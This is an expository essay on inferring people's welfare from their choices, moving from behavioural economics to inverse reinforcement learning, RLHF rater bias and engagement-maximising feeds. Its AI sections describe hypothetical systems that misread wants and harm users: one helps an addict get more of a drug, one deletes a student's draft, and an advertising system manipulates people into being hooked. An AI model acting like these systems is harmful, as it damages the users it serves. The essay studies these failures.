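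Where the evidence is thin, Bernheim and Rangel would call a choice provisionally suspect and work out the ranking both with and without it.

### Choices that don't fit with the rest

An analyst could instead keep the choices that fit together and drop the rest. But any choice is coherent on its own, so he needs a natural way to group them. Bernheim and Rangel think present bias offers one. A present-biased person who commits to a whole plan at once judges all of it from one point in time. If she decides in stages, her point of view shifts along the way, so the analyst drops those decisions.

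Suppose a woman has $100 to spend over three days. Her satisfaction each day is the logarithm of the amount she spends, and she gives satisfaction on later days half the weight of today's (β = 0.5, δ = 1). Even if she settles all her remaining spending at once, the plans she would choose on different days still conflict, but the plan she would choose on the first day comes out best.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Value to her on day 1 |
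|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: her choice on day 1 | $50 | $25 | $25 | 7.131 |
| B: her choice on day 2, after spending $50 | $50 | $33.33 | $16.67 | 7.072 |
| C: another possible plan | $51 | $24.50 | $24.50 | 7.130 |

P* doesn't rank A against B, because she chooses A on day 1 and B on day 2. It does rank C above B. Those two plans differ in what she spends on day 1, so she can choose between them only on day 1, when she would take C. In the same way, each plan other than A ranks below some other plan. No plan ranks above A, because on day 1 she would choose A over all the others.

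Bernheim and Rangel see this as support for judging people by their long-run plans, since one day's impatience hardly matters in a long life. The support seems weaker than they suggest. The first day's plan is favoured only because nobody can choose past spending, and people don't necessarily see their interests more clearly on that day. An analyst who started from day 2 would favour the split of the remaining $50 in plan B. The argument also applies only when options vary smoothly. The man with the phone can only scroll or go to bed. He chooses one the day before and the other in the evening, and coherence gives no reason to disregard either choice.

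How often he makes each choice doesn't settle which one is the mistake. He would choose bed on every earlier day, so counting days favours bed. But he may face the decision mostly in the evening, in which case counting actual decisions favours scrolling. He may also see his options most clearly in a setting that rarely occurs.

### Asking people which choice to trust

Asking the smoker whether her morning or her night choices should count doesn't settle the question, because her answer is one more choice, and adding a choice to the domain can remove P* rankings but never add one. To gain a ranking, the analyst must drop the choices she says shouldn't count, and for that he needs a reason to trust her answer more than those choices. If he asks her whether that answer should count, her reply is another choice that needs the same support, and so on without end. Bernheim and Rangel add that the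 answers might never agree, with each one overturning the last.

A person's view of their own choices can still help if it comes with information. If a man reports that he misread a label, the analyst learns what he knew when he chose and can exclude the choice for that reason.

### Finding out what people believed

To show that someone acted on a false belief, an analyst has to know what that person believed, and a single choice doesn't reveal that. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a woman is offered two bets on the next toss. The first gives her blueberries for tails and huckleberries for heads, and the second gives her the reverse. She picks the first. If she thinks tails is due, she likes blueberries more, but if she expects the run of heads to continue, she likes huckleberries more.

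Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, would separate the two with a bet on the same toss. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance. If she still bets on tails, she must think tails has a better than 55% chance of coming up, which is the gambler's fallacy. Once the analyst knows she believes this, her choice of fruit shows that she prefers blueberries.

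This reasoning assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. An economist could insist that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. That would be a strange taste, but her choices couldn't rule it out. Köszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that every conclusion about welfare rests on some assumption that choices can't test, so economists who allow for mistakes are no worse off than those who assume people are rational.

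Bets can also reveal people's false beliefs about themselves. The man with the phone could win a small sum for correctly predicting whether he will scroll. If he keeps betting that he won't and keeps losing, he is mispredicting his own behavior, although the bets don't show whether the cause is present bias or projection bias. The sum has to be too small to change what he does, since otherwise he might go to bed just to win the bet.

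Köszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues asked long-time heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated when asked would pay significantly less than those who were deprived, even though both groups would receive the dose in the same future situation. At least one group was therefore misjudging a craving that both knew well, and teenagers who have never felt it may misjudge it more.

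### Comparing people with experts

When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound. Economists have done something similar for ordinary shoppers, using experts' choices as the benchmark.

A store-brand painkiller can cost a third as much as the advertised brand, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) found that pharmacists chose the national brand of headache remedy 9% of the time, and the average consumer 26%. If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, about two-thirds (17 of every 26) of the average shopper's national-brand purchases are mistakes. For staples such as salt and sugar, the national-brand share of chefs' purchases was 12 percentage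 points lower than that of comparable non-chefs. Across 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that mistakes explain a sizeable share of the extra that people pay for health brands, but much less for most food and drink.

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, applied the idea to sugary drinks. They surveyed American households about nutrition and self-control and compared the answers with what the households bought. They estimate that the average household would buy 31% to 37% less if it knew as much as dietitians do and had no self-control problems.

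These comparisons assume that experts have the same tastes as everyone else. This is fairly safe for painkillers, since the two pills contain the same drug, but less safe for soda, because people who care a lot about their health are more likely to study nutrition. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) describe another limit of such evidence in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. If someone knows all the health effects and still thinks the drink is worth it, citing facts he already accepts can't show that he is wrong.

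Testing people's understanding directly avoids the comparison with experts, but it misses some errors. Bernheim and colleagues gave people choices with one right answer, such as $16 or 0.5 × $30, and asked them to fill in a table showing what each option paid. Those who filled it in correctly chose the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the rest. But a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. Asking people how confident they were worked less well. When the options were lotteries, people often reported low confidence because they might be unlucky or because the options seemed about equally good, and neither reason means they chose badly.

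### Letting people revise their choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their own inconsistencies in a laboratory experiment with 110 subjects:

1. Subjects decided whether to let certain rules choose for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C.
2. They chose between lotteries, in problems designed to tempt them into breaking the rules.
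3. They saw where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither.

Subjects accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time, but accepted rules with the opposite conclusions only about 10% of the time. They broke the standard rules about as often whether or not they had accepted them. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a standard rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) uses a similar procedure to measure how much risk people want to take.

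Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the revised choices because subjects knew more when they made them, which is an advantage over a simple vote on which choice should count. But some subjects may have changed their answers just because an experimenter had pointed out a conflict. The opposite rules help check for this, since few people have any reason to want to follow them.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found that subjects revised towards the standard rule significantly more than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that a lottery chosen from three should also be chosen from any two that include it. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. The independence rule says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which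 is chosen. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit this rule and 31% to fit its opposite.

Even a sincere revision may not show which choice was the mistake. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A can remove the cycle by changing any one of the three choices. The smoker could become consistent by giving up either her morning cigarettes or her nighttime requests.

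### People whom the frame doesn't sway

Analysts usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell whose choices would conflict. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what analysts can still learn. Suppose 40% of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. Goldin and Reck assume that customers face one policy or the other at random, that a default only pulls people towards itself, and that anyone who would choose the same option under both policies really prefers it.

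The 40% who opted in and the 35% who opted out all went against their default, so 40% of customers want to share their data and 35% want privacy. Among these 75%, 53% (40 out of 75) want to share. The other 25% go along with whatever the default is, so their choices don't show which they prefer. Anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could therefore want to share.

An analyst can narrow the range by adjusting for differences between the people who follow the default and those who don't. Another way is to find something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow a default without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck applied their approach to an employer's pension plan and found that a large majority of the employees unaffected by the default preferred to enrol. But employees' preferences were strongly related to how easily the default swayed them, so an analyst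 can't assume that the other employees had the same preferences.

The calculation is unreliable if some customers distrust defaults and reject whatever the company has preselected. Most customers could then prefer one option even though most chose the other under both policies. The method also treats any choice that stays the same under different defaults as a preference. The man who believes his tonic lowers his blood pressure would buy it under any default, so his choice would count as revealing what he prefers.

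### Paying to be held to a plan

Commitment contracts test the smoker's night-time wishes more strictly, because she has to risk money on them. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a six-month savings account. Those who signed up got their money back if they passed a urine test for nicotine at the end, and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but the offered group as a whole was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group. If the offer made no difference to those who declined, it raised the pass rate of those who signed up by about 27 points. The effect was still there in surprise tests at twelve months.

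The results are good evidence that the contract helped some people quit, but weaker evidence about what smokers in general want. The 89% who declined may have been content to smoke, confident that they could quit without help, or short of cash. Some of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits.

Signing a commitment contract may not even show that a person wants to be held to a plan. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others for going too often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can have wanted both, so much of the demand probably came from confusion or a wish to please the experimenters. An analyst who ignored everyday choices whenever they conflicted with a contract would sometimes discard a considered choice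 and keep a careless one.

### Evidence from the brain

Bernheim and Rangel's case for dropping cue-driven drug use relies partly on neuroscience. Zhu proposes four conditions that such evidence must meet before it can guide judgements about welfare:

- The brain signal tracks the quantity it is supposed to measure, and does so in more than one kind of task.
- The signal can separate rival explanations of the same choices, or the analyst acknowledges the rivals that remain.
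- The analyst states and defends a standard of welfare.
- Any policy based on the evidence is workable and fair, and respects privacy.

Better experiments could meet the first two conditions. At present, the link between dopamine and forecasts of reward is best established in simple conditioning tasks. The studies of smokers that Zhu reviews mostly measured their responses to smoking cues in a scanner, not their decisions about whether to buy cigarettes. Zhu thinks brain data add nothing where behaviour already reveals the size of a bias, as it can when a government is setting a corrective tax.

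The third condition is the most awkward for Bernheim and Rangel. A scan showing that a man can't see is a good reason to disregard the choices he made from a written description, because everyone agrees that he needed to read it. A scan showing a cue-driven craving is different, because the analyst can call the craving a malfunction only after deciding that the addict's calmer preferences are the ones that count. Becker and Murphy could accept the scan and reply that the cue had raised the drug's value to the addict.

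Under Zhu's conditions, an analyst must at least state that decision openly. But nobody has yet used them to audit published studies. Two analysts could also apply them to the same policy and disagree because they started from different models of how people choose.

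## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a machine what a person wants

An economist who calls a smoker's craving a malfunction is making an assumption about which actions reflect the smoker's wishes, and can state it openly. A computer program that learns from people's behaviour also relies on such an assumption, often one that nobody has stated.

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns to act in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, or reward inference, the program observes a person's behaviour and estimates the reward function she is pursuing. If engineers only want to copy an expert driver, the estimate doesn't have to match what the driver wants, as long as the copy drives well, but a program meant to serve her needs an estimate that does match.

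Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture". Its defining challenge is determining whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Engineers usually take the objective as given and work out how to achieve it, but when they try to infer a person's reward function from behaviour, they face the same challenge as economists.

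### Noisy rationality

Most work on reward inference has assumed noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often and make costly slips less often than cheap ones. The chance that a person picks option a is proportional to

e^(α × U(a)),

where U(a) is how much she values a, and α is how reliably she picks what she values more. If α is 0, she picks at random. With two options and α = 1, the formula turns the frequency of her choices into a difference in value:

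U(a) − U(b) = ln(share of times she picks a / share of times she picks b).

Suppose a man has the kind of addiction that Bernheim and Rangel describe. In the cold mode he never wants to use the drug, but on 30% of days a cue puts him in the hot mode and he uses it. The formula gives ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the program infers that he prefers going without. Then he moves to a street with more cues, and his use rises to 60% of days, although his preferences haven't changed. The formula now gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, so the program infers that he prefers the drug. If its job is to get him what he wants, it will help him get more.

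Adjusting α doesn't help, because it changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign. Watching him for longer only makes the program assign a higher probability to the same conclusion.

A better program would allow for cues. If cues force him to use on a share p of days, and he chooses to use on a share q of the others, he uses on p + (1 − p)q of all days. A total of 60% can't show whether he never wants the drug (p = 0.6, q = 0), uses only by choice (p = 0, q = 0.6), or is somewhere in between (for example, p = 0.3, q ≈ 0.43).

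### One behaviour, many possible wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general:

1. Suppose the program already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so watching her any longer would teach it nothing.
2. Her behaviour is the product of a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases.
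3. Take any reward function at all. Some planner turns it into exactly her behaviour. One that always does is the planner that ignores what she wants and produces that behaviour regardless.
4. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the man uses the drug whenever he encounters a cue and never otherwise. Each row of the table is then consistent with everything he does.

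| How he turns wants into actions | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Rationally: he does what he values most | The drug when there is a cue, and to go without when there isn't |
| Indifferently: he would act the same whatever he wanted | Nothing |
| Perversely: he does what he values least | To go without when there is a cue, and the drug when there isn't |
| Sensibly, except that cues force him to use | To stay off the drug |

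Becker and Murphy would give the rational reading. The indifferent and perverse readings are absurd, and a scientist might hope to rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour can reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The rational, indifferent and perverse pairs are hardly any longer than that. To write the rational pair, for example, a programmer takes the program for his behaviour, gives a score of 1 to whatever that program does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to pick the highest score. The sensible pair must also specify details such as which uses are mistakes and how strongly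 each cue affects him.

Favouring the simplest explanation of behaviour can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. A program might model someone as wanting to be healthy and being fairly good at it. If a programmer reverses the sign of both the reward function and the planner's response to it, the program models someone who wants to be ill and is fairly bad at it. The new program produces the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer.

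The argument about opposites holds in any ordinary programming language. The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it by arguing that a full account of human error would need a lot of detail. It would have to include, for instance, that an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

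A program therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Köszegi and Rabin had reached a similar conclusion about inferring welfare from choices. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of them. That may make it good at guessing what people want, but it would still be relying on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. These assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

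Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation is right, but only if the reader knew what each variable stood for. Brain scans are hard to interpret for the same reason.

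### Telling the program about the bias

Some researchers respond by adding known biases to the planner by hand, while others try to learn the planner from data, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. A third approach is to work out how inaccurate the planner can be before the inferred wants are badly wrong.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences with a model that allows for false beliefs and a form of present bias. They simulated a man walking to lunch whose shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. If he takes that route and ends up eating doughnuts, he may have failed to foresee the temptation. If he takes a longer route to the café, he may be avoiding the doughnut shop. Over three outings he eats doughnuts twice and takes the long route to the café once.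 A model without present bias infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the long walk as a random slip. Their model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café.

When they showed the same outings to 50 people, 54% said he preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is consistent with an even split. Even close agreement would show only that the program's normative assumptions matched people's, not that those assumptions were right.

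Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that a bias can make a person's wants easier to infer. In one simulation, of a car merging into traffic, a driver who plans well ahead merges the same way however much he cares about speed, so his driving reveals nothing about that. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed will go off the road to overtake. Across four sets of goals, the short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about half the information needed to tell them apart, while the far-sighted driver's supplied almost none. In simpler simulated worlds, nearly every bias they tried, at some strength, allowed better inference than perfect rationality did.

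The same could be true of the man with the addiction. If he stays at home to avoid cues, he reveals that he wants to stay off the drug, whereas a man unaffected by cues would have no reason to stay in. But if the program doesn't account for cues, it may infer that he dislikes parties. When Chan and colleagues had the program wrongly assume noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was often good enough. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference about a real person's goals without first assuming something about how that person errs.

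Even a program that knows exactly how someone discounts the future may not be able to work out what is best for her. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1 to the customer, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. She divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

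Now suppose Dina discounts in the same way but wants different things. She likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | Clara | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as she sees it once she is a member | −1 | −1 |
| What she does | Buys, goes home | Buys, goes home |
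| Best plan, counting every step fully | Buy and exercise (13) | Buy and go home (1) |

If both occasionally slip, they even slip equally often, because the formula for noisy rationality depends only on the values they see when they choose. A program that nagged both women to exercise would help Clara and harm Dina. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment, however much data the program has from it. A different choice could tell them apart. If offered a binding appointment to exercise the next day, Clara would accept and Dina would refuse, but the program would have to find or create such an offer.

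### Learning the bias from other tasks

If nobody knows which bias a person has, a program might learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A program that assumed she overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could rewrite it.

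To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added one of two further assumptions: that her goals in some of the tasks are known, or that she is close to rational. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people moving around a grid, then used it to infer what those people wanted. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a plan based on its inferences would earn.

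Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the method that was given some of their wants earned 89.5%. The same network earned 79.7% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect rationality. Without either of the further assumptions, it earned between −4% and 3%, which is consistent with the theorem.

Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. When people were biased but made no random slips, it did worse than an exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality. For people who were naive about their own impatience, for example, the learned planner earned 91% and the exact planner 96%. But for people who had no bias and did make random slips, the exact planner earned only about 9%, while the learned planner again earned 91%.

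The assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks is doubtful for the man with the addiction. Cues for the drug may have no effect on how he buys groceries, so watching him shop would reveal little about his lapses. And someone must already know what he wants in the tasks the program learns from.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors about what she wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that they need not. If an adversary could choose exactly where the model goes wrong, a tiny error about her behaviour could produce a huge error about her wants. But such errors are contrived, and under a condition that excludes them, they prove that

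expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of her behaviour.

The number c is larger when wrong guesses about what she wants fit her behaviour clearly worse. Roughly, the condition requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, either in simulations or with people playing a spacecraft-landing game.

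This bound is little help with the man with the addiction, because noisy rationality predicts his behaviour badly. If he values the drug at 3 less than going without, the formula predicts that he will use it on about 5% of days, but he uses it on 60%.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. A wrong value of α is harmless because it doesn't change the inferred ranking of plans. But if the program is even slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, there is no useful guarantee about what it infers.

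Suppose a woman discounts the future, giving rewards next year 94% of the weight of rewards this year. Losing 94 now and gaining 100 next year cancel out for her, so such a pair can be part of what she wants without affecting anything she does. A program that assumes a weight of 95% values the pair at 95 − 94 = 1, and has to infer another reward, which doesn't exist, to explain why she doesn't pursue it. Making the pair a million times larger makes this false reward a million times larger too.

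This result describes the worst case but not how often it happens. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also object to the measure of error, which can count two reward functions as close even when they rank every plan in opposite orders. These objections are strong if a program has to work out from scratch what is good for someone. Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result is still useful when engineers already know which few things matter, as in landing a spacecraft.

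### From watching to testing

More recently, in *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what a program could learn by intervening. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while a program sees only the choices. Suppose he is choosing between sources of advice, and one of them is right half the time. He recognises all its successes but mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, so it seems to him to be right 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose source was right 70% of the time would behave identically. If the same holds for every source, no program that sees only their choices can tell the two users apart, however long it watches.

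Confirmation bias is different, because the user dismisses more failures the more he trusts a source, so he can get stuck with a bad one for ever. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether a program could detect this bias just by watching, but they prove that it can do so with a test. If the program makes a trusted source fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on the source, while a biased user who is confident enough in it will stay. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, because he responds to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. It also requires designers to give people bad results on purpose.

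If an experimenter removed the cues from the street of the man with the addiction and he stopped using the drug, that would show that cues had caused his use. But the rational reading in the table would still fit his behaviour.

Some errors disappear as people gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that the program can infer that person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. These results are of little help with addiction, where mistakes can become more frequent with practice.

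Developers who train chatbots on human ratings face the same problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual method assumes raters answer rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational the rater is assumed to be for each piece of feedback, so that answers that look biased count for less. This is a graded version of Bernheim and Rangel's practice of dropping suspect choices, and someone still has to decide which answers are suspect.

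A program that can intervene can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Even a system that assigns this conclusion a low probability may manipulate people. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to leaving a man alone. It assigns a 5% probability that, once hooked on a product, he would truly want it, which would be worth 200, and a 95% probability that being hooked would be worth only 1 to him. Hooking him has an expected value of 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 1 = 10.95, which is more than 10, so the system does it despite assigning a 95% probability to his being worse off.

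## What happens when a platform maximises engagement

A platform can harm people even while trying to please them, if its designers treat time spent as a measure of benefit. Engagement means the measured use of a service, such as clicks, viewing time, session length and return visits. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Like the party host with the bowl of crisps, the platform can't tell from consumption alone whether people are happy, but unlike the host, it can also change the product itself.

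### Two systems and one feed

A user in the model watches a feed of short videos, one after another. Her reflective system looks ahead and cares how well she spends her time. Her impulsive system reacts only to the video she has just seen. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a video takes.
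- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective system stays interested. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive system, so that she watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

Each session has two phases. In the first, she is still interested, so hooks make no difference. She loses interest with probability 1 − q after each video, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each video leaves her better off by v − W. In the second phase she wants to leave, but can't until a video fails to hook her. She watches at least one unwanted video with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) videos on average. Each of them costs her W. Altogether,

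average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app. It foresees the second phase, so the user stays away if her average utility would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
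| Many hooks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As many hooks as she will accept | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| More hooks than that | 0.9 | Above 5/6 | She quits | 0 |
| No hooks, but more interesting | 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Starting from the first feed, the platform can raise the average session from 10 videos to 15 in two ways. One removes all the benefit she gets from the app, and the other increases it by half. The distribution of session lengths would differ between these two feeds, but it can't always show which feed benefits her more, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. For example, if v were 3, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 would give her a utility of 16, while one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 would give her 1.

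Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of zero. The platform's designers would see engagement climb steadily as they added hooks, then collapse when she quit. This could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

### When longer sessions are better

Hooks are one of two reasons the most engaging feed may not be the best one for the user. The other is that such a feed may hold her interest for longer but give her less per video, like a long series of lessons where one short video would have been enough. For example, a feed with v = 1.2, q = 0.95 and no hooks keeps her for 20 videos and gives her a utility of 4, while the first feed in the table keeps her for 10 videos and gives her a utility of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most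 engaging feed is strictly worse for the user than the best one, it has either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower v.

Adding hooks can make a feed better, because videos that are hard to leave may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Her utility then increases from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, where she watches 11 videos. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90 and she watches 18.6 videos. A platform that kept raising p to increase engagement would help her at first and then harm her, and it couldn't tell from session lengths where her utility began to fall.

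There are also conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If p never exceeds m, and the average value of every available feed is within b of some figure v₀, the utility the user loses is at most

2b × (session length on the best feed) + m(v₀ + b)/(1 − m).

With m = 0.05, v₀ = 1.5 and a best session of 10 videos, she loses at most 0.28 out of a utility of about 5 if b is 0.01, and at most 2.08 if b is 0.1. So the guarantee is strong only when the feeds are very similar in value, and the platform can't observe their value.

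### Autoplay, breaks and a little extra data

In the model, autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective system fewer chances to take over. If turning autoplay on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. But the platform can draw this conclusion only if its designers are right about how autoplay works.

Reminders to take a break have the opposite effect. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a reminder that takes as long as a video, has no value, and neither hooks the user nor satisfies her interest. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a mixed feed works like a single feed with the average p, q and v of its parts. Adding the reminders to the feed with p = 5/6 shortens her sessions from 15 items to 14.1 and raises her utility from 0 to 0.9. Adding them to the feed with no hooks would waste her time and lower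 her utility from 5 to 3.9. If many users leave straight after a reminder, this suggests that hooks were keeping them there.

A company can also detect some of the harm if it counts active users as well as measuring session length. Suppose W is 1 for half the users and 0.8 for the rest, and the platform raises p from 0.8 to 0.85. Those who stay now watch 15.7 videos instead of 14, but everyone with a W of 1 quits. If the platform had lengthened sessions by raising q instead, nobody would have quit.

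Asking users how they feel after a session can mislead a platform that only compares long sessions with short ones. On the feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, sessions of 10 videos leave the user worse off by 0.3 on average, while sessions of 40 leave her better off by 8.5, because she was probably interested for most of a session that long. The longest sessions look best, even though hooks have reduced her average utility from 5 to 1. When p is higher than q, she regrets the longest sessions. Comparing answers between versions of the feed is safer.

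The platform could also ask how much she had wanted to watch. If she wanted 10 videos and watched 14, the 4 unwanted videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. But minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, because a user who has quit watches no unwanted videos, and in the example where v rises with p, the best feed includes one per session.

### Letting users choose what to watch

Some platforms show several previews and let the user pick. A longer list is more likely to contain something good, but each preview is another chance to hook her. If each has a 10% chance of hooking her, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five previews and 65% with ten. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore tend to show too many. Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it shows too few. In that case, having more to choose from makes the user more willing to leave when nothing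 is good enough, so she watches less and is better off.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, focus on which items people choose, not on how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants, and a temptation value, and she picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose she weighs them equally:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
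|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Comedy | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Gossip on another app | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Studying for an exam | 12 | 0 | 6 |

If her alternative is the gossip, recommending the documentary fails, because she leaves for the other app and gets 1. Recommending the comedy keeps her and gives her 6. If her alternative is studying, recommending the comedy harms her, because it draws her away from studying, which is worth 12. A well-meaning platform therefore needs to know what she would do otherwise, as well as which items are most enriching.

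### Cravings, foresight and the true self

Kleinberg and colleagues separate moreishness from addiction, because in their model past use doesn't change the user. Past use does change the user in Becker and Murphy's theory, and in Bernheim and Rangel's it makes the hot mode more likely. Leaving out this effect matters because the model measures utility against the user's alternatives. On a feed with p = 0.9, a user's utility would be 5 − 9 = −4, so she would stay away. But if months of heavy use had cost her friends and sleep, reducing the value of her alternatives, W, from 1 to 0.5, her utility from the same feed would be 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and she would keep coming back.

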